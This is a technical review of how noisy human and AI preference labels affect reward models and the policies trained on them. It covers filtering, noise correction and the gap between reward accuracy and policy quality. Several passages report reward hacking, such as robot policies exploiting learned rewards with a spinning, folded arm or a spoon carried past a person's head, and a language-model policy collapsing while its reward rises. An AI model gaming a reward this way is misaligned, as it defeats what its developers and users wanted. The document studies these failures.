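For a label that names a winner, surprise is the ordinary training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded answer. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a reversed answer gets at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its loss is at least

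−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.5, for example, every reversed label has a loss of at least 0.93. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous round. Its cutoff is the value of the formula plus a margin, which is larger early in training so that the filter doesn't reject unfamiliar clips too soon. Labels with a loss below the cutoff stay in the training data. If the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning the model gives the recorded answer a probability of less than one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label. It leaves out the labels in between.

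A filter like this needs a sensible reward model from the start, so before any labelling, RIME trains the reward model to score how novel a situation is. The policy is learning to seek out novel situations at the same stage.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on, and with label smoothing. These are the results when the synthetic labeller reversed 30% of its answers:

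| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with label smoothing | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (reward earned) | 431 | 425 | 741 |
| Four-legged robot (reward earned) | 125 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button (success rate) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| Hammering (success rate) | 9% | 4% | 59% |

The improvements are large, though results varied widely between runs, especially in hammering. RIME did not help on a running "cheetah", where it averaged 602 over error rates from 10% to 30%, compared with 605 for PEBBLE. On the walker with 30% errors, the filter needed the initial training of the reward model to work well. RIME scored 457 without that training and 483 without the filter, little better than PEBBLE.

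RIME also needs more labels as errors become more common. The walker's score fell from 741 with 1,000 labels to 493 with 500. At an error rate of 45%, RIME scored 164 with 1,000 labels and only 313 with 10,000.

Even with 40% of the labels wrong, ten times as many labels raised the walker's score only from 498 to 555. By Chowdhury and colleagues' measure, 10,000 labels with 40% errors are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, and 500 labels with 10% errors are equivalent to 320. Yet RIME scored 909 with the 500 labels. Either the filter fails to use much of the information in very noisy labels, or the measure, which comes from a simplified setting, overestimates their value here.

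### From random flips to real people

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students labelled clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Each student gave 100 answers for RIME and labelled clips for PEBBLE in the same sessions, without knowing which clip came from which algorithm. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

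If these errors had come from flipping labels at random, 100 labels would have been only as useful as about four clean ones, hardly enough to teach a backflip. The students probably disagreed with the formula mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, or noticed aspects of a good backflip that the formula missed. Simulations that flip labels at random can therefore underestimate the usefulness of human labels with the same error rate. Simulations also usually keep the error rate fixed, whereas agreement in the walker study changed a lot as the policies improved.

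The same simulations are too optimistic when workers share errors, because RIME filters each label using a reward model trained on the other labels. Suppose a misleading feature causes 70% of workers to choose the worse clip on a certain kind of pair. A reward model that fits these labels gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, which is a loss of 1.20. The cutoff settled at 0.97 in the walker experiment and 0.71 in the button task, both below that loss, so RIME would discard the correct labels and keep the wrong ones, raising the error rate on these pairs from 70% to 100%.

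Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are more like human errors. Until those exist, a developer can test a filter on real data by asking a careful expert to judge a sample of the discarded pairs without seeing the original labels. If the expert agrees with most of the discarded labels, the filter is removing good data.

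## Crowd preference labels for language models

Unlike robot tasks and Atari games, chatbot answers have no score that can show when a label is wrong, so people who buy labels for language models mostly judge labellers by how often they agree with each other or with the researchers.

### Labellers in the early experiments

OpenAI's researchers bought the labels for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) from Scale AI, a labelling company. Each labeller saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. The researchers gave the labellers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons they had labelled themselves, but the two groups agreed only 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would have given 25%. Even people who understood the task in similar ways and tried to be consistent disagreed a lot. This made quality control difficult, because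 a careless answer looks the same as an honest disagreement. The researchers also warned against relying on the same labellers to judge the finished model, because training rewards the model for exploiting labellers' quirks, and labellers who share a quirk are unlikely to notice.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers made simpler choices between two summaries and were paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. They agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. The researchers did little better, agreeing with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but they agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from oversights or different readings of the task, which a conversation can fix, although people also give way to each other in discussions.

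Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, about what independent errors would produce. If every labeller and researcher picked the better summary 83% of the time, any two of them would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher on 78%. Differences in taste could produce the same figures. Excluding the labellers with the lowest agreement rates did not help.

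*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used a screening test to select labellers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the test favoured people whose labels matched the researchers'. The selected labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different material, so the difference doesn't show that screening lowers agreement, but there is also no sign here that screening raises it.

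### Language models as labellers

Preference labels now come from people, language models or both. Among the public datasets that Pan and colleagues (2026) examined, people labelled HelpSteer, SHP and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's chatbot dialogues), a language model labelled UltraFeedback, and PKU-SafeRLHF has labels from both. Other datasets, such as MultiPref, combine labels from crowd workers and experts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that language models increasingly replace human evaluators, but human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

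In early tests, language models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. *UltraFeedback* (2023) asked three people to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual person 59.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The paper concluded that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones, but any reasonably accurate labeller should match a majority more often than an individual, because voting removes some of the individuals' random error.

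Larger models also agreed with people more often. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences between summaries 78.0% of the time, a smaller version 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. The smaller models may have done worse partly because the order of the two summaries influenced them more. These models are years out of date, and current models would probably do better.

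Using one model to label a whole dataset replaces errors that vary between workers with errors that repeat across the dataset. A model that favours long answers, for example, will favour them on every pair, and asking it again won't correct the bias. Crowd workers could introduce the same problem by copying a chatbot's choices. Two workers who consult the same chatbot will usually agree, even when it is wrong, so checking agreement between workers wouldn't reveal the copying.

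### Estimating noise without a true answer

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates for preference labels, most of which are between 20% and 40%. Human labellers had noise rates of 19% to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The rates for AI labellers ranged from 15% to 42%, depending on the task.

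These rates count every disagreement with a reference as the labeller's error. For example, the table lists 22% noise for AI labels on summaries because *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports 78.0% agreement with human labels. But those human labels contain mistakes too. If they are right 83% of the time, as the agreement between labellers suggests, and the errors are independent, an AI labeller that matches them 78% of the time is right 92% of the time, so its noise rate would be 8%. The true rate would be higher if the AI labeller made the same mistakes as people.

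Cleanlab, the software that Pan and colleagues used to flag suspect labels, needs a classifier that predicts each label after training on other examples. For each class, the standard method calculates the classifier's average confidence on examples with that label, and uses this average as a threshold. If a response has the label "bad" but the classifier's confidence in "good" exceeds the threshold for "good", the program counts the label as suspect. The estimated noise rate is the share of labels it flags. These are the results for the five datasets:

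| Dataset | What the labels record | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in each response | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness of each response | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score of each response | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two responses is better | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two responses is better | 47.8% |

The low rates all come from datasets of individually rated responses, while the high rates come from datasets of comparisons, which may explain most of the gap. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, but the estimate covers about twice as many samples (321,600, of which 125,334 were flagged). Pan and colleagues therefore appear to have treated every winner as a good response and every loser as a bad one.

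A classifier that judges responses one at a time will contradict many such labels even if every comparison is correct. Suppose the two responses in each pair are random draws from the same pool. In a quarter of pairs both are below average, so the winner is a poor response labelled good, and in another quarter both are above average, so the loser is a good response labelled bad. A classifier that judged quality perfectly would therefore contradict 25% of the labels. If responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, the figure rises towards 50%.

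The 38.97% for HH-RLHF is therefore not an estimate of how many comparisons people got wrong. A better guide is how often AI labellers disagreed with people about the same two responses, which was 28% to 31% for this dataset in Gao and colleagues' table. If both kinds of labeller do better than chance and make independent errors, the human error rate is at most the disagreement rate, about 31%, and probably a good deal lower, since some of the disagreements must come from the AI labellers' errors.

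### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether there is always a preference to measure. Surveys since the 1960s have shown that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again. The researchers call such answers "non-attitudes" and distinguish them from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and misreadings of the task. They accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, on which people probably have stable preferences. They are concerned with questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

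In two datasets, some people had rated identical or similar items more than once on a scale from 0 to 100, so their consistency could be checked. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' answers, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical items clearly different scores. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as misreadings and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Those proportions apply only to ratings that already conflicted, not to all ratings.

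In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the least consistent raters can favour one side as well as reduce noise, because consistency can be correlated with the ratings people give. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a buyer could not have used them to screen these raters out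 in advance.

According to the abstract, this filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the two rater groups' averages. If both groups rated equally often, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. Removing raters at random would also have changed some majorities, because close votes are easy to overturn.

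It's also unclear whether the consistent raters were more accurate. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 will rarely contradict themselves by 15 points, so high ratings may have caused some of the apparent consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Comparisons may be more consistent than ratings, since a person with no stable idea of what a score of 50 means may still reliably prefer a good answer to a bad one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a finding that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both people and AI labellers. But comparisons are not very stable either. In the three-day retest, the ten participants repeated their original preference only 68% of the time.

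Whether raters contradict themselves matters for voting because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains, a majority recovers the target only if the labels are noisy samples of one stable preference. Most public datasets can't be used to check for self-contradiction, since they often lack reliable records of who gave each label and rarely show the same answer to the same person twice. A developer who collects new labels can make this check possible with little extra labeling by repeating a small share of the questions to the same raters.

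### Effects on the reward model

Researchers usually test how much noise a method tolerates by taking labels they trust and corrupting some of them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* used HelpSteer2, in which people compared two answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Its reward model learns thresholds that divide the reward gap into a band for each point on the scale, and gives the most weight to the bands nearest the predicted gap. With three bands, this would be Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

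The experiment replaced some of the labels with random points on the scale. Three of the seven points favour the wrong answer, so a random label reverses a preference 43% of the time and turns it into a tie 14% of the time. These are the scores on RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench:

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
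| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Replacing half the labels lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on RewardBench and by 2.5 points on RM-Bench, where the model trained on clean labels was already less accurate. On RewardBench, accuracy fell much more on difficult chat questions (from 0.728 to 0.636) than on safety questions (from 0.897 to 0.878).

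Small differences in the table may be due to chance. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored 0.619 with half the labels replaced by random ones but 0.668 with all replaced. A model can't learn to reason from random labels, so scores must vary by at least several points for reasons unrelated to label quality.

The experiment also moved labels one step up or down the scale. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench score was 0.846, about the same as with clean labels. But a one-step move can only turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", so it never reverses a preference. The result shows that the model tolerates imprecision about how much better an answer is, but gives little evidence about how it handles mistakes over which answer is better.

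Another approach is to stop the reward model from relying on superficial features. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from many features whose values and weights can't be negative, and train the model to set most of them near zero. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.123 with their model, compared with 0.488 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

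Duan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 40,000 comparisons with noise rates of 10% to 40%. At 40%, their model did up to 16.7% better than the ordinary one and roughly matched an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% noise. Part of this advantage is unrelated to noise, since their model also did better without added errors (74.2% against 68.8% on unseen comparisons from the same source).

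### Correcting noisy labels with a few clean ones

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of clean labels to estimate the probability that each item's label is flipped, which can't be estimated from noisy labels alone. It works with labels on single responses, such as likes and dislikes, because users of a product rarely compare two answers.

Let μ be the probability that a good response gets the label "bad", and ν the probability that a bad one gets the label "good". Both can differ from response to response. If t is the true probability that a response is good, the recorded label is "good" with probability

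(1 − μ − ν)t + ν.

When μ and ν are equal, this is the earlier formula for a flip rate e. To undo the errors, CleanRM writes "good" as r = 1 and "bad" as r = 0, and replaces r with

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, for example, a "good" label becomes 1.17 and a "bad" label becomes −0.5. Neither value makes sense as a single label, but the averages are right. A good response gets 1.17 with probability 0.9 and −0.5 with probability 0.1, which averages to 1. A bad response gets 1.17 with probability 0.3 and −0.5 with probability 0.7, which averages to 0.

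A small neural network estimates the error rates μ and ν for each response. CleanRM then uses optimal transport to match the corrected labels to the clean ones, pairing responses that are as similar as possible in both content and label. Training adjusts the estimates to make the corrected labels better resemble the clean labels on similar responses. The reward model then trains with a version of Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss that uses these separate error rates.

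In the tests, 5% of the training labels stayed clean and a program corrupted the rest, with error rates that depended on another reward model's score for each response. The main measure was R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explained. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.187, worse than always predicting the average. CleanRM reached 0.343, compared with 0.291 for the best of 20 rival methods. On UltraFeedback, CleanRM raised R² from 0.383 to 0.483, and on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.652 to 0.803.

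Much of the improvement came from estimating a separate error rate for each response. With a single rate for all responses, R² on HelpSteer was only 0.100. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' result for comparisons and has the same weakness. The simulated errors followed a formula based on the response, so a network that takes the response as input could learn them. Errors from tired or distracted workers may be much harder to predict.

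The main comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, training only on the clean 5%. All the methods started from an existing reward model and trained only a small network on top of it, so a few thousand clean labels might have trained that network fairly well.

### Effects on the trained policy

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise on the policy directly. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A small language model, with 770 million parameters, then wrote eight answers to each prompt. They grouped the answers into four random pairs, labelled each pair by the reward model's scores and corrupted some of the labels. They then trained the language model on these pairs with DPO and counted how often its new answers scored higher than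 the original model's.

Gao and colleagues found that moderate noise did limited damage on both tasks, summarising posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. Below a noise rate of 30%, a ten-percentage-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the original more than half the time, but with 50% wrong it became worse than the original.

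The large number of comparisons helps explain why training still worked at a noise rate of 45%. The summarising task had about 93,000 training prompts with four pairs each, or about 372,000 comparisons. By Chowdhury and colleagues' measure, these are equivalent to about 60,000 clean labels at 30% noise, but only 3,700 at 45% and none at 50%. A project with a few thousand comparisons would probably have problems at a much lower noise rate.

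Gao and colleagues also compared a simulated labeller that flipped all pairs at the same rate with one that erred mostly on close pairs. The two did similar harm at equal noise rates, but this is weak evidence against the view that mistakes on close pairs matter less, because the labellers differ clearly only when noise is low and does little harm. At 20% noise on the summarising task, the second labeller reversed about 1% of pairs with a true gap of 4 and 44% of pairs with a gap of 0.2. At 40% noise, it reversed 26% and 49% respectively, so it also made many mistakes on easy pairs.

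Removing the closest pairs improved the policy when the errors were concentrated in those pairs, even though it discarded more than half the data. It did not help when all pairs had the same flip rate, because the remaining labels were just as noisy. This was a favourable test of filtering because the team used the true scores to identify the closest pairs. Stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, generally didn't help and sometimes made the policy worse.

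The CleanRM experiments allow a comparison between the accuracy of reward models and the behaviour of policies. The team trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with several methods, used them to train the language model Qwen3-8B, and tested it on three sets of harmful requests. The scores are the share of safe responses:

| Reward model training | R² | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
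| Uncorrected | 0.652 | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.354 | 0.623 |
| NDX | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.401 | 0.647 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |

More accurate reward models produced safer policies in every column, and the order was the same when the team trained LLaMA-3.1-8B instead. But the gain in R² poorly predicted the gain in safety. Going from uncorrected training to FasTEN raised R² by 0.081 and the HarmBench score by 2.4 points, while going from TrainRef to CleanRM raised them by 0.032 and 4.5 points.

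The effect on the policy also varied between studies. SelectiveRM, from the earlier paper by Pan and colleagues that estimated the noise in public datasets, leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses. In that paper, it raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF by 0.130 but HarmBench scores by only one to two points. In the CleanRM experiments, it raised R² by 0.117 and HarmBench scores by 6 and 13 points. The two studies trained different language models, one of which already gave safe responses 95% of the time.

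These scores measure only safety. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the results can't show whether the policies stayed helpful. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on clean labels, which would show how much of the damage from noisy labels the corrections repaired.

### Who decides which labels are clean

All these corrections assume that each item has a true label and that disagreement with it is error. *CleanRM* gives an example in which one answer offers practical help and another offers sympathy. In the example, the true preference is for practical help, so the choice of someone who values emotional support and picks the sympathetic answer counts as noise.

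Ghafouri and colleagues discuss almost the same disagreement but interpret it differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer carefully and consistently, so neither has made a mistake, and the buyer should clarify the question. If people understand the question the same way and still disagree, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements in preference data to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style, which supports treating many of these cases as something other than error.

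The choice affects what a correction does to the data. Suppose 70% of raters approve of a practical answer and 30% don't, while the experts who supply the clean labels all approve of it. The method estimates μ = 0.3 and ν = 0, and corrects the approval rate from 0.7 to 0.7 / (1 − 0.3) = 1. If the 30% were careless, this recovers the true approval rate. If they wanted sympathy, it removes their preference from the training data, and the reward model will look more accurate when tested against the experts' labels.

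## Why label accuracy alone does not decide whether a policy can be learned

Suppose a developer ranks 12 recordings by collecting one label on each of the 66 pairs, and 11 labels are wrong. Label accuracy is 83%, towards the upper end of the range for the Mechanical Turk Atari labels. The simplest way to rank them is to count each recording's wins. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, because every pair has one label.

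If the wrong labels are on the 11 pairs of neighbours in the true ranking, each recording in the middle loses a win against the one just below it and gains a win against the one just above, so its total stays the same. The best recording drops from 11 wins to 10 and ties with the second best, and the worst rises from 0 to 1 and ties with the second worst. The rest of the order is correct. But if the wrong labels are on all 11 comparisons involving the best recording, it has no wins and comes last.

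Training moves a policy towards whatever scores highest, so the top of the ranking matters most. Here is what comes top for four sets of wrong labels:

| Wrong labels | Label accuracy | Resulting order | Top recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 pairs of neighbours | 83% | Correct, with a tie at each end | Best or second best |
| All 11 pairs with the best recording | 83% | Best one last | Second best |
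| All 11 pairs with the worst recording | 83% | Worst one first | Worst |
| All 55 pairs without the best recording | 17% | Best one first, the rest reversed | Best |

A policy that copied the top-ranked recording would do perfectly with labels that were 17% accurate and as badly as possible with labels that were 83% accurate. Checking the labels for consistency would not reveal the problem either. The harmless errors in the first row create ten three-way cycles. The labels in the other three rows are consistent, so a reward model could fit every label in those rows.

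With n items, n − 1 wrong labels are enough to rank the worst item first. That is 2/n of all pairs, or 17% for 12 items but only 0.2% for 1,000. Robots and language models can behave in far more than 1,000 ways, so a policy could be terrible even if 99.8% of the labels are correct. Real errors are rarely arranged this badly, though, so accuracy may still be a useful guide in practice.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how useful accuracy is when errors are random. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each copy, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved when trained on the copy instead of the true reward. Under reinforcement learning, the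 copy's accuracy correlated at 0.64 with this share, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation, and equally accurate reward models could lead to quite different policies.

Accuracy best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when the test pairs set a top-ranked answer against a middling one. This fits the example of the 12 recordings, since an improving policy soon produces mostly good answers and needs a reward that can tell them apart. Accuracy probably predicts the outcome less well with human labels than it did in this study, because all ten reward models started from the same language model and one of them served as the "true" reward.

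### Correct labels that lead to the wrong reward

A learned reward can be wrong even when every label is right, if nobody compared the pairs that matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves this for a single choice among three actions, where the first is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action. Two others almost always take the second and occasionally take the first. A fourth always takes the third. Three labels, all correct, each rank one of the other demonstrators above the fourth.

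The proof fits a reward with the T-REX loss and requires the rewards of the three actions to be non-negative and add up to 1. The best fit gives the whole reward to the second action, because two of the three labels favour demonstrators who mostly take that action and only one favours the demonstrator who takes the first. A policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore earns no true reward. If the two mixed demonstrators take the first action 1% of the time, the total loss on the three labels is 1.33 for the fitted reward and 1.69 for the true one.

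No label compares the best demonstrator with the two mixed ones. Adding those two comparisons would make the true reward the best fit. The limit on the total reward also contributes to the failure. Without it, a neural network could score the first and second actions far above the third, but the three labels would still not determine which of those two should score higher.

### Behaviour that nobody labelled

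A reward model can also be accurate on recorded behaviour and wrong about behaviour that was never recorded. Tien and colleagues reported three such cases, including the itch-scratching robot. When a robot arm had to reach a target, the learned reward picked the better behaviour in 96.6% of unseen pairs, but the policy trained on it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. When a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, the learned reward was 97.6% accurate, but the policy succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% with the true reward.

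Training did maximise the learned reward. On the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. In the recordings, the arm's speed was slightly correlated with success, so the reward model gave a little credit for speed. The policy folded the arm and spun it faster than in any recording. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth. The robot carried the food past the mouth and behind the person's head.

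These rewards were learned from correct labels. When Tien and colleagues repeated the tests with four imperfect synthetic labellers, including one that reversed 10% of its answers, the policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to a worse policy than a model trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

They also measured the distance between each learned reward and the true reward. The rewards learned from imperfect labels were closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels when measured on the recorded behaviour, but further from it when measured on the behaviour of the trained policies. A test set drawn from the same recordings as the training data could therefore make the noisy labels look harmless.

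Removing inputs irrelevant to the task, such as joint speed, helped a great deal in the reaching task. It did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model needed the misleading input, the spoon's position. Penalising the policy for straying from the recorded behaviour made performance even worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Collecting new labels on the policy's own behaviour addresses the cause more directly, as it did for the Atari policies that exploited frozen reward models.

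### How hard the policy pushes on the reward

The damage from a flaw in the reward also depends on how the policy uses the reward. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, can make any answer at most n times as likely as before. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw, best-of-16 sampling returns such an answer at most 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can learn to give such answers to every prompt.

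Accuracy should therefore predict the results of best-of-n sampling better than those of reinforcement learning. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark in which most questions require the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models.

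The same paper used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified the poor ones, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not help at all, because they had started from a different language model than the policy. Results also got worse when the reward model had trained on a different mix of prompts. A developer therefore can't safely choose a reward model by its accuracy on somebody else's data.

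*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast between two language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. The accuracies of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of science, coding and instruction following.

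Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy can then earn a high reward by adding bullet points to anything. The researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the stated reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, it rated the reasons unsound in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

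Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of choices that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures probably overstate the difference, because there were only about seven reward models, and on one benchmark their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. The collapsed policy alone could also explain much of the high correlation.

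In one training experiment, rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct choices raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but raised the share of correct choices with unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when both the choice and the reason were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29%. Policies trained with the second version averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the first version and 53.9 before training. Crowd labels usually record a choice without a reason, so they can't be used for this kind of training unless the buyer also asks some workers to explain their answers.

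### Rewards that are too flat to learn from

A policy can learn very slowly even from a reward that ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) traces this to low reward variance, where variance measures how much rewards differ across the policy's own answers to a prompt. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a variance of 0.167. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 put the answers in the same order, but their variance is 2,500 times smaller, so training gets only a weak signal about which answer to favour.

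Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 2,500 times smaller, this minimum time is about 14 times as long. They also prove that a policy can learn quickly from a nearly useless ranking. In their example, one good answer gets a high reward and all the others may be ranked wrongly, much like the last row of the table of recordings. With n possible answers, the ranking's accuracy can be as low as 2/n.

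Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so variances can be meaningfully compared only when the rewards are on the same scale. Developers commonly rescale rewards before training, as Razin and colleagues did, so it is not a problem in itself here that flipped labels shrink the gaps between rewards. The problem arises when most of a reward model's range is taken up by answers that the policy rarely gives.

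To test the theory, they trained a small language model, with a strong existing reward model standing in for the truth. Five learned reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth was the true reward, altered to keep the ranking but reduce the spread. These are some of the values at the start of training:

| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
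|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned, half from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Learned, none from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, flattened | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The policy learned much more slowly from the flattened reward than from less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

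The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which was perfectly accurate but deliberately made flat, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, policies that used the learned rewards stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall. In another test, with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policies. Accuracy still affects how good the learned policy is, while variance mainly affects how fast it learns.

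An earlier experiment appeared to show that a reward model can be too accurate. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. For relevance and completeness, the reward models that produced better policies also gave more variable rewards, which fits Razin and colleagues' explanation, but for factuality they gave less variable rewards.

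However, the evidence for a paradox is weak. The researchers had no true reward, so they graded the policies with three other reward models, which were right only 70% to 78% of the time. On relevance, the grader's accuracy was 69.6%, while the most accurate reward model used for training reached 69%. A policy could therefore look better because it suited the grader's mistakes. The reward models also differed in how long they had trained, so overfitting could explain the results just as well as accuracy.

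### When an answer key replaces the reward model

For tasks such as mathematics, developers can skip the reward model and check the policy's final answer against a stored one. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and several studies had reported that it works almost as well when the stored answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one influential dataset were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checker sometimes failed to match equivalent answers written in different formats.

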